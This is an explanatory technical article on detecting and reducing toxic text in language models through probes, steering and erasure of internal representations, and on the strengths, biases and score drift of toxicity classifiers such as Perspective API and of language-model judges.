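# Detecting and reducing toxic text through the geometry of language-model representations

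## Toxic text and the vectors inside a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it turns every word or word fragment into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and revises that vector in steps. The positions of these vectors carry information about the text, including whether it is insulting, hateful or threatening. Researchers have tried to use that information to detect toxic text and to make a model write less of it. Standard alternatives include detecting toxicity with a text classifier, a separate model that scores text, and reducing it with further training or a list of banned words.

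The usual definition of toxicity comes from moderating online comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation, and call the judgement complex and subjective. In practice, a text counts as toxic if human raters labelled it toxic or a classifier trained on such labels gives it a high score.

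Harmfulness is separate from toxicity. A request or an answer is harmful if it would help cause harm. "Only an idiot would believe that" is mildly toxic but doesn't help anyone cause harm. "Could you please explain how to open my neighbour's front door without leaving marks?" is polite, but an answer might help a burglar. A good toxicity detector should let the second sentence through, so a result about toxicity does not automatically hold for harmfulness, or vice versa.

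### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Take the sentence "Only an idiot would believe that". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each. In GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 that toxicity researchers still use a great deal, that vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers. The running vector for each token is its residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block:

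h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the vector at any layer is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything the blocks have added so far. (This leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because the vector is a sum, we can measure how far any single block pushed it in a given direction.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each block has several heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one. It does this by comparing the token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of those tokens and applying the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, mapped back into the residual stream. At "believe", a head might give weight 0.7 to "idiot",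 0.2 to "would" and 0.1 to "believe" itself. The vector at "believe" then carries much information about the insult two words earlier. Because attention moves information in this way, a detector can often use only the last token's vector, or the average of all the tokens' vectors, instead of examining each word separately.

The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, after which an MLP combines them into a feature for the bridge itself. The block consists of many neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium, and its output is a sum over them:

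MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The dot product kᵢ · x multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The activation function σ mostly lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones; the simplest version, ReLU, sets every negative number to zero. The value vector vᵢ is fixed once training ends. Only the coefficient mᵢ depends on the text. (Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which the coefficient comes from two dot products multiplied together, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.)

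The name "value vector" comes from earlier work that treated the block as a memory, with the k vectors as keys and the v vectors as the values stored under them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) built on this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They showed that adding mᵢvᵢ multiplies the unnormalised probability of each possible next token by exp(e · mᵢvᵢ), where e is that token's embedding. If e · vᵢ is 0.5 and the neuron's activation mᵢ is 4, the factor is exp(2), about 7.4. They then asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 tokens that each value vector promotes most. For one vector in the small GPT-2, the list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Across 120 sampled vectors, the students could tie 37% of the top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Some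 value vectors in GPT-2 promote insults and swearwords.

### Directions, regions and crowding

"Geometry" here covers directions, subspaces and regions in the space of a model's vectors. A direction is a vector of length one, and its dot product with a token's vector x measures how far x extends that way. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after scaling both to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few directions, as two directions span a plane. The MLP's neurons divide the space into regions. With ReLU, neuron i is on where kᵢ · x is positive (ignoring constant terms), so each neuron has a flat boundary, and thousands of these boundaries separate the regions. Within one region, the same neurons are on and the block acts as a single linear map. One can also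 measure the distance from x to the nearest boundary.

Most work on toxicity uses directions and relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction, that the dot product with that direction measures how much of the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. The strong version, that all concepts work this way, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts work this way, is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that a failed case is not one of those concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend that every claim specify the model, layer, concept and data it covers.

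In a study of Othello, the board game, the accuracy of linear classifiers depended on how researchers labelled the stones. They trained a small GPT on game records and then used the classifiers to try to recover the board from its activations. The classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were black and white, but 99% when they were "mine" and "yours". The claim that "toxicity is a direction" therefore can't be tested until it specifies the model, the layer and the comments, as in "a linear classifier on layer 12 of GPT-2 medium separates these toxic comments from those clean ones".

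A space of 1,024 dimensions holds only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent the extra features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a reading of one feature picks up 31% of its neighbour. This interference does little harm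 as long as the two features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are consistent with it, but they can arise in other ways too.

If it holds, any edit to toxicity also changes some other feature at least slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. The more entangled the toxic direction is, the more a change along it also changes another feature.

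### Detecting, steering and erasing in two dimensions

Suppose a model's vectors had only two entries, and that an insulting sentence had the vector (1, 3) and a civil one (2, −1).

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold b. Let w be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let b be 1.7. The insulting sentence scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 and the civil one 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Only the insulting sentence scores above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as toxic. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score minus the threshold, converts the scores to probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21. In practice, a computer fits w and b to thousands of labelled texts, and the finished probe does only this calculation.

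Steering subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction w, replacing x with x − αw. Since w has length one, the probe score falls by exactly α.

Erasing removes the part of a vector x that lies along a direction v. It replaces x with (I − vvᵀ)x, which equals x − (v · x)v. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and vvᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part along v. The numbers below use v = w and α = 2.

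| | Insulting sentence | Civil sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vector | (1, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Probe score | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Vector after subtracting 2w | (−0.2, 1.4) | (0.8, −2.6) |
| Probe score | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Vector after erasing w | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.76, −1.32) |
| Probe score | 0 | 0 |

Steering moved the civil sentence as far as the insulting one, although the civil sentence needed no correction. Erasing removed 3.0 units from the insulting sentence and 0.4 from the civil one, and the original probe no longer separates them. A new probe along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to w, still does, giving the erased vectors scores of −1.0 and 2.2. Some methods erase a whole subspace because erasing one direction only disables the probe that uses it.

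The example also shows entanglement. If the second entry measured strong emotion of any kind, including joy, subtracting 2w would also remove 1.6 units of emotion from every sentence, because the direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 with w.

Nothing so far shows that w affects what the model writes. Many other directions, such as (−1, 4), separate the two sentences equally well. If most of the toxic comments in a training set came from quarrels about football, a probe could do well using a direction for football, and subtracting that direction would change the subject but not the tone. Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate: that a linear probe can recover a feature from a representation, and that the model's later computation uses that feature. Probing supports only the first claim. Testing the second requires changing the activations along w and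 checking whether the output becomes less toxic, ideally by more than it does after an equal change in a random direction. Even a successful test would not show that toxic output depends only on w. For detection alone, a direction that is merely correlated with toxicity may be good enough, as long as the correlation holds in new texts.

### The texts

Most of the data come from four collections. The oldest is the Jigsaw toxic comment set of 2017, named after a unit of Google. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on a version with 561,808 comments, each marked toxic or non-toxic.

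Civil Comments is larger, with nearly two million comments on news articles from a commenting platform that has since closed. Up to ten people rated each comment, and the label is the share who found it toxic, as *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) describes. For example, a comment that six of ten raters called toxic has the label 0.6. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn these labels into a yes or a no. About 450,000 of the comments also have labels for the identities they mention, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The choice of raters may also matter. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used 25,500 of these comments to study how pools of raters with different identities label the same text.

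A detector could do well on either set largely by spotting swearwords, but that is hard on *ToxiGen*, where 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or profanity. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to produce its 274,186 statements, half of them toxic, about 13 minority groups. For 14,174 of these, they used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier would get wrong. Most labels are based on the kind of prompt used to produce a statement, not on a person's reading of it. Annotators who checked a difficult subset called 94.5% of the toxic examples hate speech, so the labels seem fairly sound.

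*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tests the toxicity of what a model writes. The researchers split about 100,000 web sentences in half, gave the first halves to language models and scored the continuations with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, whose scores have known biases. Around 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves. On each of 1,225 prompts, all five untreated models tested produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more out of 1. Later work uses a "challenge" subset of such prompts; Lee, Bai and colleagues count 1,199 in theirs.

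### The measures

The standard measure for detectors is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. If two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-toxic texts score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible toxic and non-toxic pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy can mislead when toxic texts are rare. If nine comments in ten are non-toxic, a program that labels every comment non-toxic is right 90% of the time. ROC-AUC avoids this problem, but a moderator cannot use it to decide where to set the threshold or to predict how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

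For generated text, researchers report a toxicity rate or an average score, and the result depends heavily on the details of the measure. If one of 25 continuations of a prompt scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1, the mean is 0.13, the share above 0.5 is 4%, and the maximum is 0.9. Gehman and colleagues report the average maximum and the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, that share was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. With PPLM, a method that shifts GPT-2's hidden vectors as it writes, the share for toxic prompts was 0.49. However, PPLM was so slow that they generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it, which left fewer chances for a toxic one to appear. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, going from 25 continuations to 10 would alone lower 0.88 to about 0.57. Prompts differ in risk, so the true effect is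 smaller, but the comparison still overstates PPLM's advantage.

A model that produced only blanks would have a toxicity rate of zero, so researchers also have to check that a method preserves the model's ordinary abilities. They usually measure how badly the model predicts ordinary text using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. GPT-2 medium has a perplexity of 21.7 on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity after an intervention is a sign of damage, but an unchanged perplexity is weaker evidence that the model is unharmed, since an average over encyclopedia articles can miss damage to how the model handles conversation or text about the groups that toxic comments tend to mention.

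### Preference training

Developers mostly change how a model behaves by training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fine-tune the model on good examples, have people choose between pairs of its answers, fit a reward model that predicts the choices, and then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, it minimises

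L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

averaged over all pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the training ties the two together. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

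When the goal of training is to reduce toxicity, y⁺ is a clean continuation and y⁻ is a toxic one. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the two texts. Any internal change that makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻ therefore lowers the loss, even if the value vectors that promote insults remain.

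## Text classifiers as detectors and as judges

Meeting the objective of preference training does not show that people would find the model's new text less toxic. Human raters are expensive, and reading thousands of toxic texts is hard on them, so researchers nearly always use a text classifier instead. For most of the past decade the usual choice was the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. It opened in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The most popular open alternative is Detoxify, a set of classifiers that the company Unitary released in 2020. Many toxicity classifiers, including some of Detoxify's, use RoBERTa, a transformer that processes text but does not generate it.

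### From ratings to a score

Developers build such a classifier from comments that people have rated. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, described its first model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Developers start with a transformer trained on general text and add a linear probe, which turns the transformer's final vector into the score. Fine-tuning trains both the probe and the rest of the network, moving the vectors for toxic and non-toxic comments far apart. A probe on a language model instead uses vectors that the model learned for predicting the next token.

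Fine-tuning typically minimises the cross-entropy

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's score and y is the raters' label. If y is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, the loss is lowest at p = y, so a comment that eight of ten raters called toxic pulls the score towards 0.8. If the developers first round the labels to yes or no, a comment that six of ten raters called toxic and one that all ten called toxic both get the label 1, and the classifier has no reason to score them differently.

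Perspective's documentation gives the same interpretation. A score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. A user quoted this on GitHub in a question to Detoxify's developers, and the reply was that Detoxify's scores work in a similar way and that 0.7 is a reasonable threshold to start from. Both scores therefore estimate how many readers would object, not how strongly. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, used ratings from a language model for this reason. Detoxify's scores also cluster near the maximum. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives examples of quite different texts that all scored above 0.995. The score might therefore hardly change if a method turned a vicious text into a merely nasty one.

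Even when read as a probability, the score depends on how common toxic text is. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.9 there means that toxic texts get this score nine times as often as non-toxic ones. If only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds become 9 × 1/9 = 1, so a comment with that score is as likely to be non-toxic as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found a gap of this size, with only 50% of participants agreeing about content that Perspective had scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Differences between people probably explain some of the gap, since setting a separate threshold for each participant raised accuracy by 86%.

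### Rival and judge

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluate it or try to outperform it, 61 use it to measure the toxicity of language models, 50 use it to study online discussion, and 29 use it to filter training data. The other 18 criticise it.

Text classifiers serve as baselines for geometric detectors and as measures of whether steering works. Detectors can be compared with classifiers using human labels. For example, detectors based on spline features, which describe where a text's tokens fall among a model's linear regions, beat several off-the-shelf classifiers. Steering experiments produce new text that nobody has rated, so the result is a classifier's score instead. *SGM* (2025), which edits neurons in models that handle both images and text, reports Perspective scores. In *GAPS* (2026), Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues evaluate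 activation steering with a RoBERTa classifier and describe this as common practice. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective both to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful training data.

### Circular evaluation

One classifier can serve as both detector and judge in the same experiment. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, reply to toxic comments. They labeled the replies with a RoBERTa classifier from Detoxify and trained linear probes to predict those labels from the model's activations. For DPO, they generated five replies to each prompt and paired the least toxic with the most toxic, using a probe to choose the pairs in one version and the classifier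 in the baseline. They then used the same classifier to count toxic replies to 100 new prompts. The toxicity rate fell from 23% to 14% with the probe's pairs and to 11% with the classifier's pairs.

The baseline had an advantage because its training pairs came from the same judge that scored it. The probe also learned from that judge, so it probably shares some of the judge's errors. The gap between 14% and 11% is three replies from a single training run, which is too small to rank the methods. Wehner and Fritz call their results noisy and did not expect the probe to do better on toxicity, which is easy to detect from the text alone.

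Training a model on a classifier's choices can lower the classifier's count of toxic replies more than it lowers the actual number. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic replies, of which 80 are open insults that the classifier catches and 20 are veiled insults that it misses. DPO on the classifier's choices removes the open insults from 70 replies, but 35 of those replies now contain veiled insults instead. The classifier's count falls by 88%, from 80 to 10, while a careful human reader's count falls by only 35%, from 100 to 65.

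Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, optimise a toxicity score even more directly. Their method makes small random changes to the prompt's embeddings, measures how these affect the score of the model's continuation, and adjusts the embeddings to lower the score until it drops below 0.5. They report the results as Perspective scores. Because the method searches for a lower score, the score alone can't show that readers would notice an improvement.

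Switching from Perspective to Detoxify only partly solves the problem, since Detoxify was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Human ratings are a better check. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), two annotators read Qwen2-7B's replies before and after an edit to the model's weights. For English, the safety classifier counted 84 unsafe replies before the edit and 7 after, while the annotators counted 88 and 3, so the classifier slightly understated the improvement. The study concerned unsafe replies rather than toxicity in the narrow sense, but it shows that a classifier's counts can be close to those of human annotators, and that checking them takes only two people and a modest sample.

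### Identity terms, dialect and veiled hate

Circularity does the most damage when the classifier's errors follow a pattern, as Perspective's do, because training can then exploit them. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where most of the comments that mentioned certain races, religions or genders were toxic. Jigsaw had already audited the raters' labels, so the problem apparently came less from wrong labels than from the choice of comments, which included too few harmless ones about these groups.

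Dialect causes a similar error. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reported that classifiers give too many high scores to African-American English, and that researchers at the Allen Institute found this persisted even after they applied the best available methods for removing bias. The errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. They add that developers who filter training data with Perspective remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about the groups it over-flags. Testing the finished model with Perspective can't reveal this loss.

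Perspective tends to miss hate that avoids insulting words, especially when recognising it depends on background knowledge. One study that Hartmann and colleagues review found that it detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. Another compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best threshold gave an F1 of 0.33, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are uncivil) and recall (the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags). These errors are partly due to misuse, because toxicity, incivility and hate speech are different things. They are also due to the design, because Perspective scores one short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in answer to what. A text that quotes a slur to condemn it can therefore score as badly as one that uses the slur as an insult.

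Some of the error comes from the raters. Hartmann and colleagues observe that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas its instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason alone. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues examine how raters' identities and beliefs bias their labels, and argue that datasets often ignore this variation. Outsiders can measure Perspective's biases, but because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, they can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused those biases. A linear probe trained on the same labelled comments can pick up the same biases.

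### Score drift and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users, and old versions were not available. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The number of *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts scored as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in the scores released with the dataset in 2020 to 11,676 when the same prompts were rescored in February 2023. The dataset had originally contained 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 of them still scored that high after rescoring.

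The change was large enough to affect comparisons between models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had scored 37 models at different times over about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations together, 13 models got a different toxicity rate and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its rate fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. They also rescored text from UDDIA, a detoxification method that was then a few months old, and its average maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone comparing a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published figure would have credited the new method with a nearly ten-point improvement that came from Jigsaw's update.

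Rescoring only the continuations creates a different problem, because the old version was also used to divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' toxicity scores rose again, especially on toxic prompts, presumably because the prompts that still counted as toxic were the worst ones. They advise researchers to rescore everything at once and to publish the generated text with the date of scoring. Saglam and Kalogerias reran all their baselines for this reason.

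As of early December 2026, researchers have less than four weeks left to use that remedy. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw's reason is that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind.

From January, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for the output of a new steering method, or check whether an old text would still get the same score. Comparisons within one paper will remain valid if its authors scored everything at the same time. Comparisons between papers will require a fixed classifier and the original continuations, which many authors may not have released. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that developers can run a new classifier on the same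 texts and see where its scores differ. The archive identifies the texts but doesn't include them, and some may disappear from their original sources.

Detoxify's weights are public, so a researcher can keep one version indefinitely. But it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service would again leave researchers dependent on a model that can change without notice under the same name. Guard models are language models that classify text as harmful or safe. They often take their definition of harm from a written policy, so researchers also need to record the policy's wording.

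### Language models as judges

The most likely successor is a general language model with a prompt that defines toxicity. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, gave eight such models Perspective's definition, along with rules for borderline cases, and compared their labels with human ones on 766 Reddit posts about AI. Only 112 of the posts were toxic, so accuracy would be misleading. They instead used Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is zero for a program that calls every post non-toxic. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.72 against the labels that the three human annotators settled on after discussing their disagreements. Before that discussion, the annotators had reached 0.69 among themselves on the more contentious half of the posts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the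 model is close to human consistency.

The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-5-mini found about 110 of the 112 toxic posts, but it flagged about 220 posts in total, about half of them non-toxic. Zhang and colleagues also tried a crude geometric method. An embedding model turned each post and the definitions of "toxic" and "non-toxic" into vectors, and each post got the label whose definition had the higher cosine similarity to it. Kappa was at most 0.04, barely better than chance. This result shows only that the direction from one definition to the other is not a useful direction for detecting toxicity. A probe trained on the same vectors might have done much better.

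*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested Perspective, which Zhang and colleagues did not. Fifteen people rated each of 521 machine-written sentences from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic). On average, Detoxify's ratings were 1.03 points too low and Perspective's were 0.82 points too low, while the language-model judges' ratings were off by 0.16. The average error on a single sentence was 1.31 points for Detoxify, 0.97 for Perspective and 0.61 for the language-model judges.

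The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' probabilities to the scale from 1 to 7. A sentence that every reader finds slightly rude should have a probability near 1, which becomes a 7, although people might rate it 3. Comparing how each method ranks the sentences would avoid this problem. But this mismatch would make the classifiers' ratings too high, and they were too low, so the classifiers seem to have missed toxicity that people saw.

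Language-model judges also have faults. Changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mainly because the judges gave higher ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. Six models ranked first under at least one combination of prompt and scale. Averaging three judges based on different models cut the deviation by about 35%. The evidence is mixed in other languages. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for rewriting toxic text in nine languages, found that a dedicated toxicity classifier beat every language-model judge in Chinese but correlated poorly with human ratings elsewhere. A hosted judge can also change or disappear, as Perspective did, so using one doesn't prevent drift.

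### The case for classifiers

A classifier needs only the text, so it can score a newspaper comment, a GPT-2 continuation and a commercial chatbot's answer on the same scale, whereas a probe works only on the activations of the model it was fitted to. One can run the text through an open model and probe that model instead, but the probe then measures nothing about the system that wrote the text. Perspective was also fast, at about a tenth of a second per request, and good enough for many purposes. Saglam and Kalogerias cite a finding that its classifications at a threshold of 0.5 agreed with human raters 88% of the time. In real-world tests of hate-speech detection, it did better than academic models, although all of them did badly.

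Outsiders can audit a classifier without access to its internals by comparing its scores on sentences that differ only in the group they mention. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed that developers publish a model's performance for each demographic group, used a Jigsaw toxicity model as one of its two examples. Jigsaw also published its models' failures with identity terms and ran a public competition to fix them. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this openness is one reason Perspective's faults are so well documented, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

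Retraining causes the drift, but it also lets developers correct such faults and keep up with new slurs. If a platform decides that a community may use a reclaimed slur about itself, its staff can relabel the relevant examples and retrain the classifier without changing any language model. To support research, they would only need to keep the old version available.

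## The regions that attention and MLP layers carve out

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) builds a toxicity detector from a geometric theory of the transformer layer. In this theory, attention limits where a token's vector can land, and the MLP block divides the surrounding space into regions. The detector reduces each layer to seven numbers, called spline features. A linear classifier trained on these features reached a ROC-AUC of 99% on the paper's own mixture of texts. Parts of the theory hold only loosely for the models used, but the features depend on only a small part of the theory.

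### One head computes a weighted average

For the i-th token, one attention head computes

head(i) = a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + … + aᵢVxᵢ

Here x₁ to xᵢ are the vectors of the tokens so far, V is a matrix that stays fixed after training, and a₁ to aᵢ are the attention weights. The output is thus a weighted average of the points Vx₁ to Vxᵢ. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is the filled triangle. The first lemma in Balestriero and colleagues is that the head's output lies in the convex hull of the transformed tokens, and that the dimension of this hull is at most the number of tokens with nonzero weight. (The true limit is one lower, since three points span only a plane.)

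The lemma implies that if the transformed tokens of a sentence all measure between 0.2 and 0.5 along some toxic direction, the head's output does too, whatever weights the head computes. This is because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it. Any amplification has to come from the matrix V or from adding the outputs of several heads.

### Several heads add their hulls

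An attention layer multiplies each head's output by that head's own output matrix and adds the results. If one head can reach any point in a set A and another any point in a set B, their total lies in the Minkowski sum A + B, the set of all sums of a point from A and a point from B.

In a two-dimensional example with three tokens and two heads, the first head's matrices send the tokens to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second head's send them to (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The convex hull of each head's three points is a triangle. The table gives the sum of the two heads' outputs when each head puts all its weight on a single token.

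| | Head 2 on token 1 | Head 2 on token 2 | Head 2 on token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 on token 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Head 1 on token 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Head 1 on token 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The six totals off the diagonal are the corners of a hexagon, and the three on the diagonal all fall on its centre. Mixed weights give other points of the hexagon. For example, suppose head 1 has weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and head 2 has weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Head 1 then contributes (0.5, 0.3) and head 2 contributes (−0.1, −0.3), so the total is (0.4, 0).

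The main theorem about attention extends this to any number of tokens and heads. The output of the attention block lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls, and the dimension of that sum is at most the total number of nonzero attention weights across all heads. In the example that bound is 3 + 3 = 6, although two triangles can't span more than four dimensions and these two lie in the same plane. For any given text the weights are fixed and the output is a single point, so the dimension describes the outputs that other weights could have produced from the same tokens.

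Attention has sharp regions only in an idealised limit, where each head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring token. The output in the example would then jump between the points in the table. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, analyse this limit with the earlier tokens held fixed. With N tokens, one head divides the space of possible queries into at most N regions, one for each highest-scoring token, and H heads together produce at most N^H. Their proof also uses a Minkowski sum, but of the key vectors, which determine the highest-scoring token, rather than the outputs. Real models use the ordinary softmax, which is smooth, so the output changes gradually between regions.

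### Counting influential tokens

Taken literally, the bound on dimension hardly constrains anything. The softmax uses exponentials, which are never exactly zero, so every head gives some weight to every token so far, and the bound is the number of tokens times the number of heads. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that Balestriero and colleagues used, has 32 heads per layer and vectors of 4,096 dimensions, according to the model list in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024). The bound therefore reaches 4,096, the whole space, at 128 tokens. Balestriero and colleagues cut their texts off at 1,024 tokens, where the bound is 32,768, or eight times the number of dimensions.

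They therefore count only the weights above a threshold and call the result the intrinsic dimension:

ID = number of pairs (head, token) with weight > 0.1 × that head's largest weight

If a head's weights are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the cut-off is a tenth of the largest, or 0.06, and the head adds three to the count because three of its weights exceed that. Their code counts these weights for the last token of the text and sums the counts over the heads of a layer. They chose a tenth because the distribution of attention weights, each divided by the largest, has its elbow at that value.

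The theorem doesn't cover this softer count, because many small weights can add up. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over 999 tokens. Each of those gets about 0.0009, which is below the cut-off of 0.01, so the count is one even though the uncounted tokens supply 90% of the average. A single dominant token also distorts the count. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies attention sinks, tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their meaning. If a sink takes 0.92 of a head's weight, the cut-off is 0.092, so the count is again one however the head divides the remaining 0.08.

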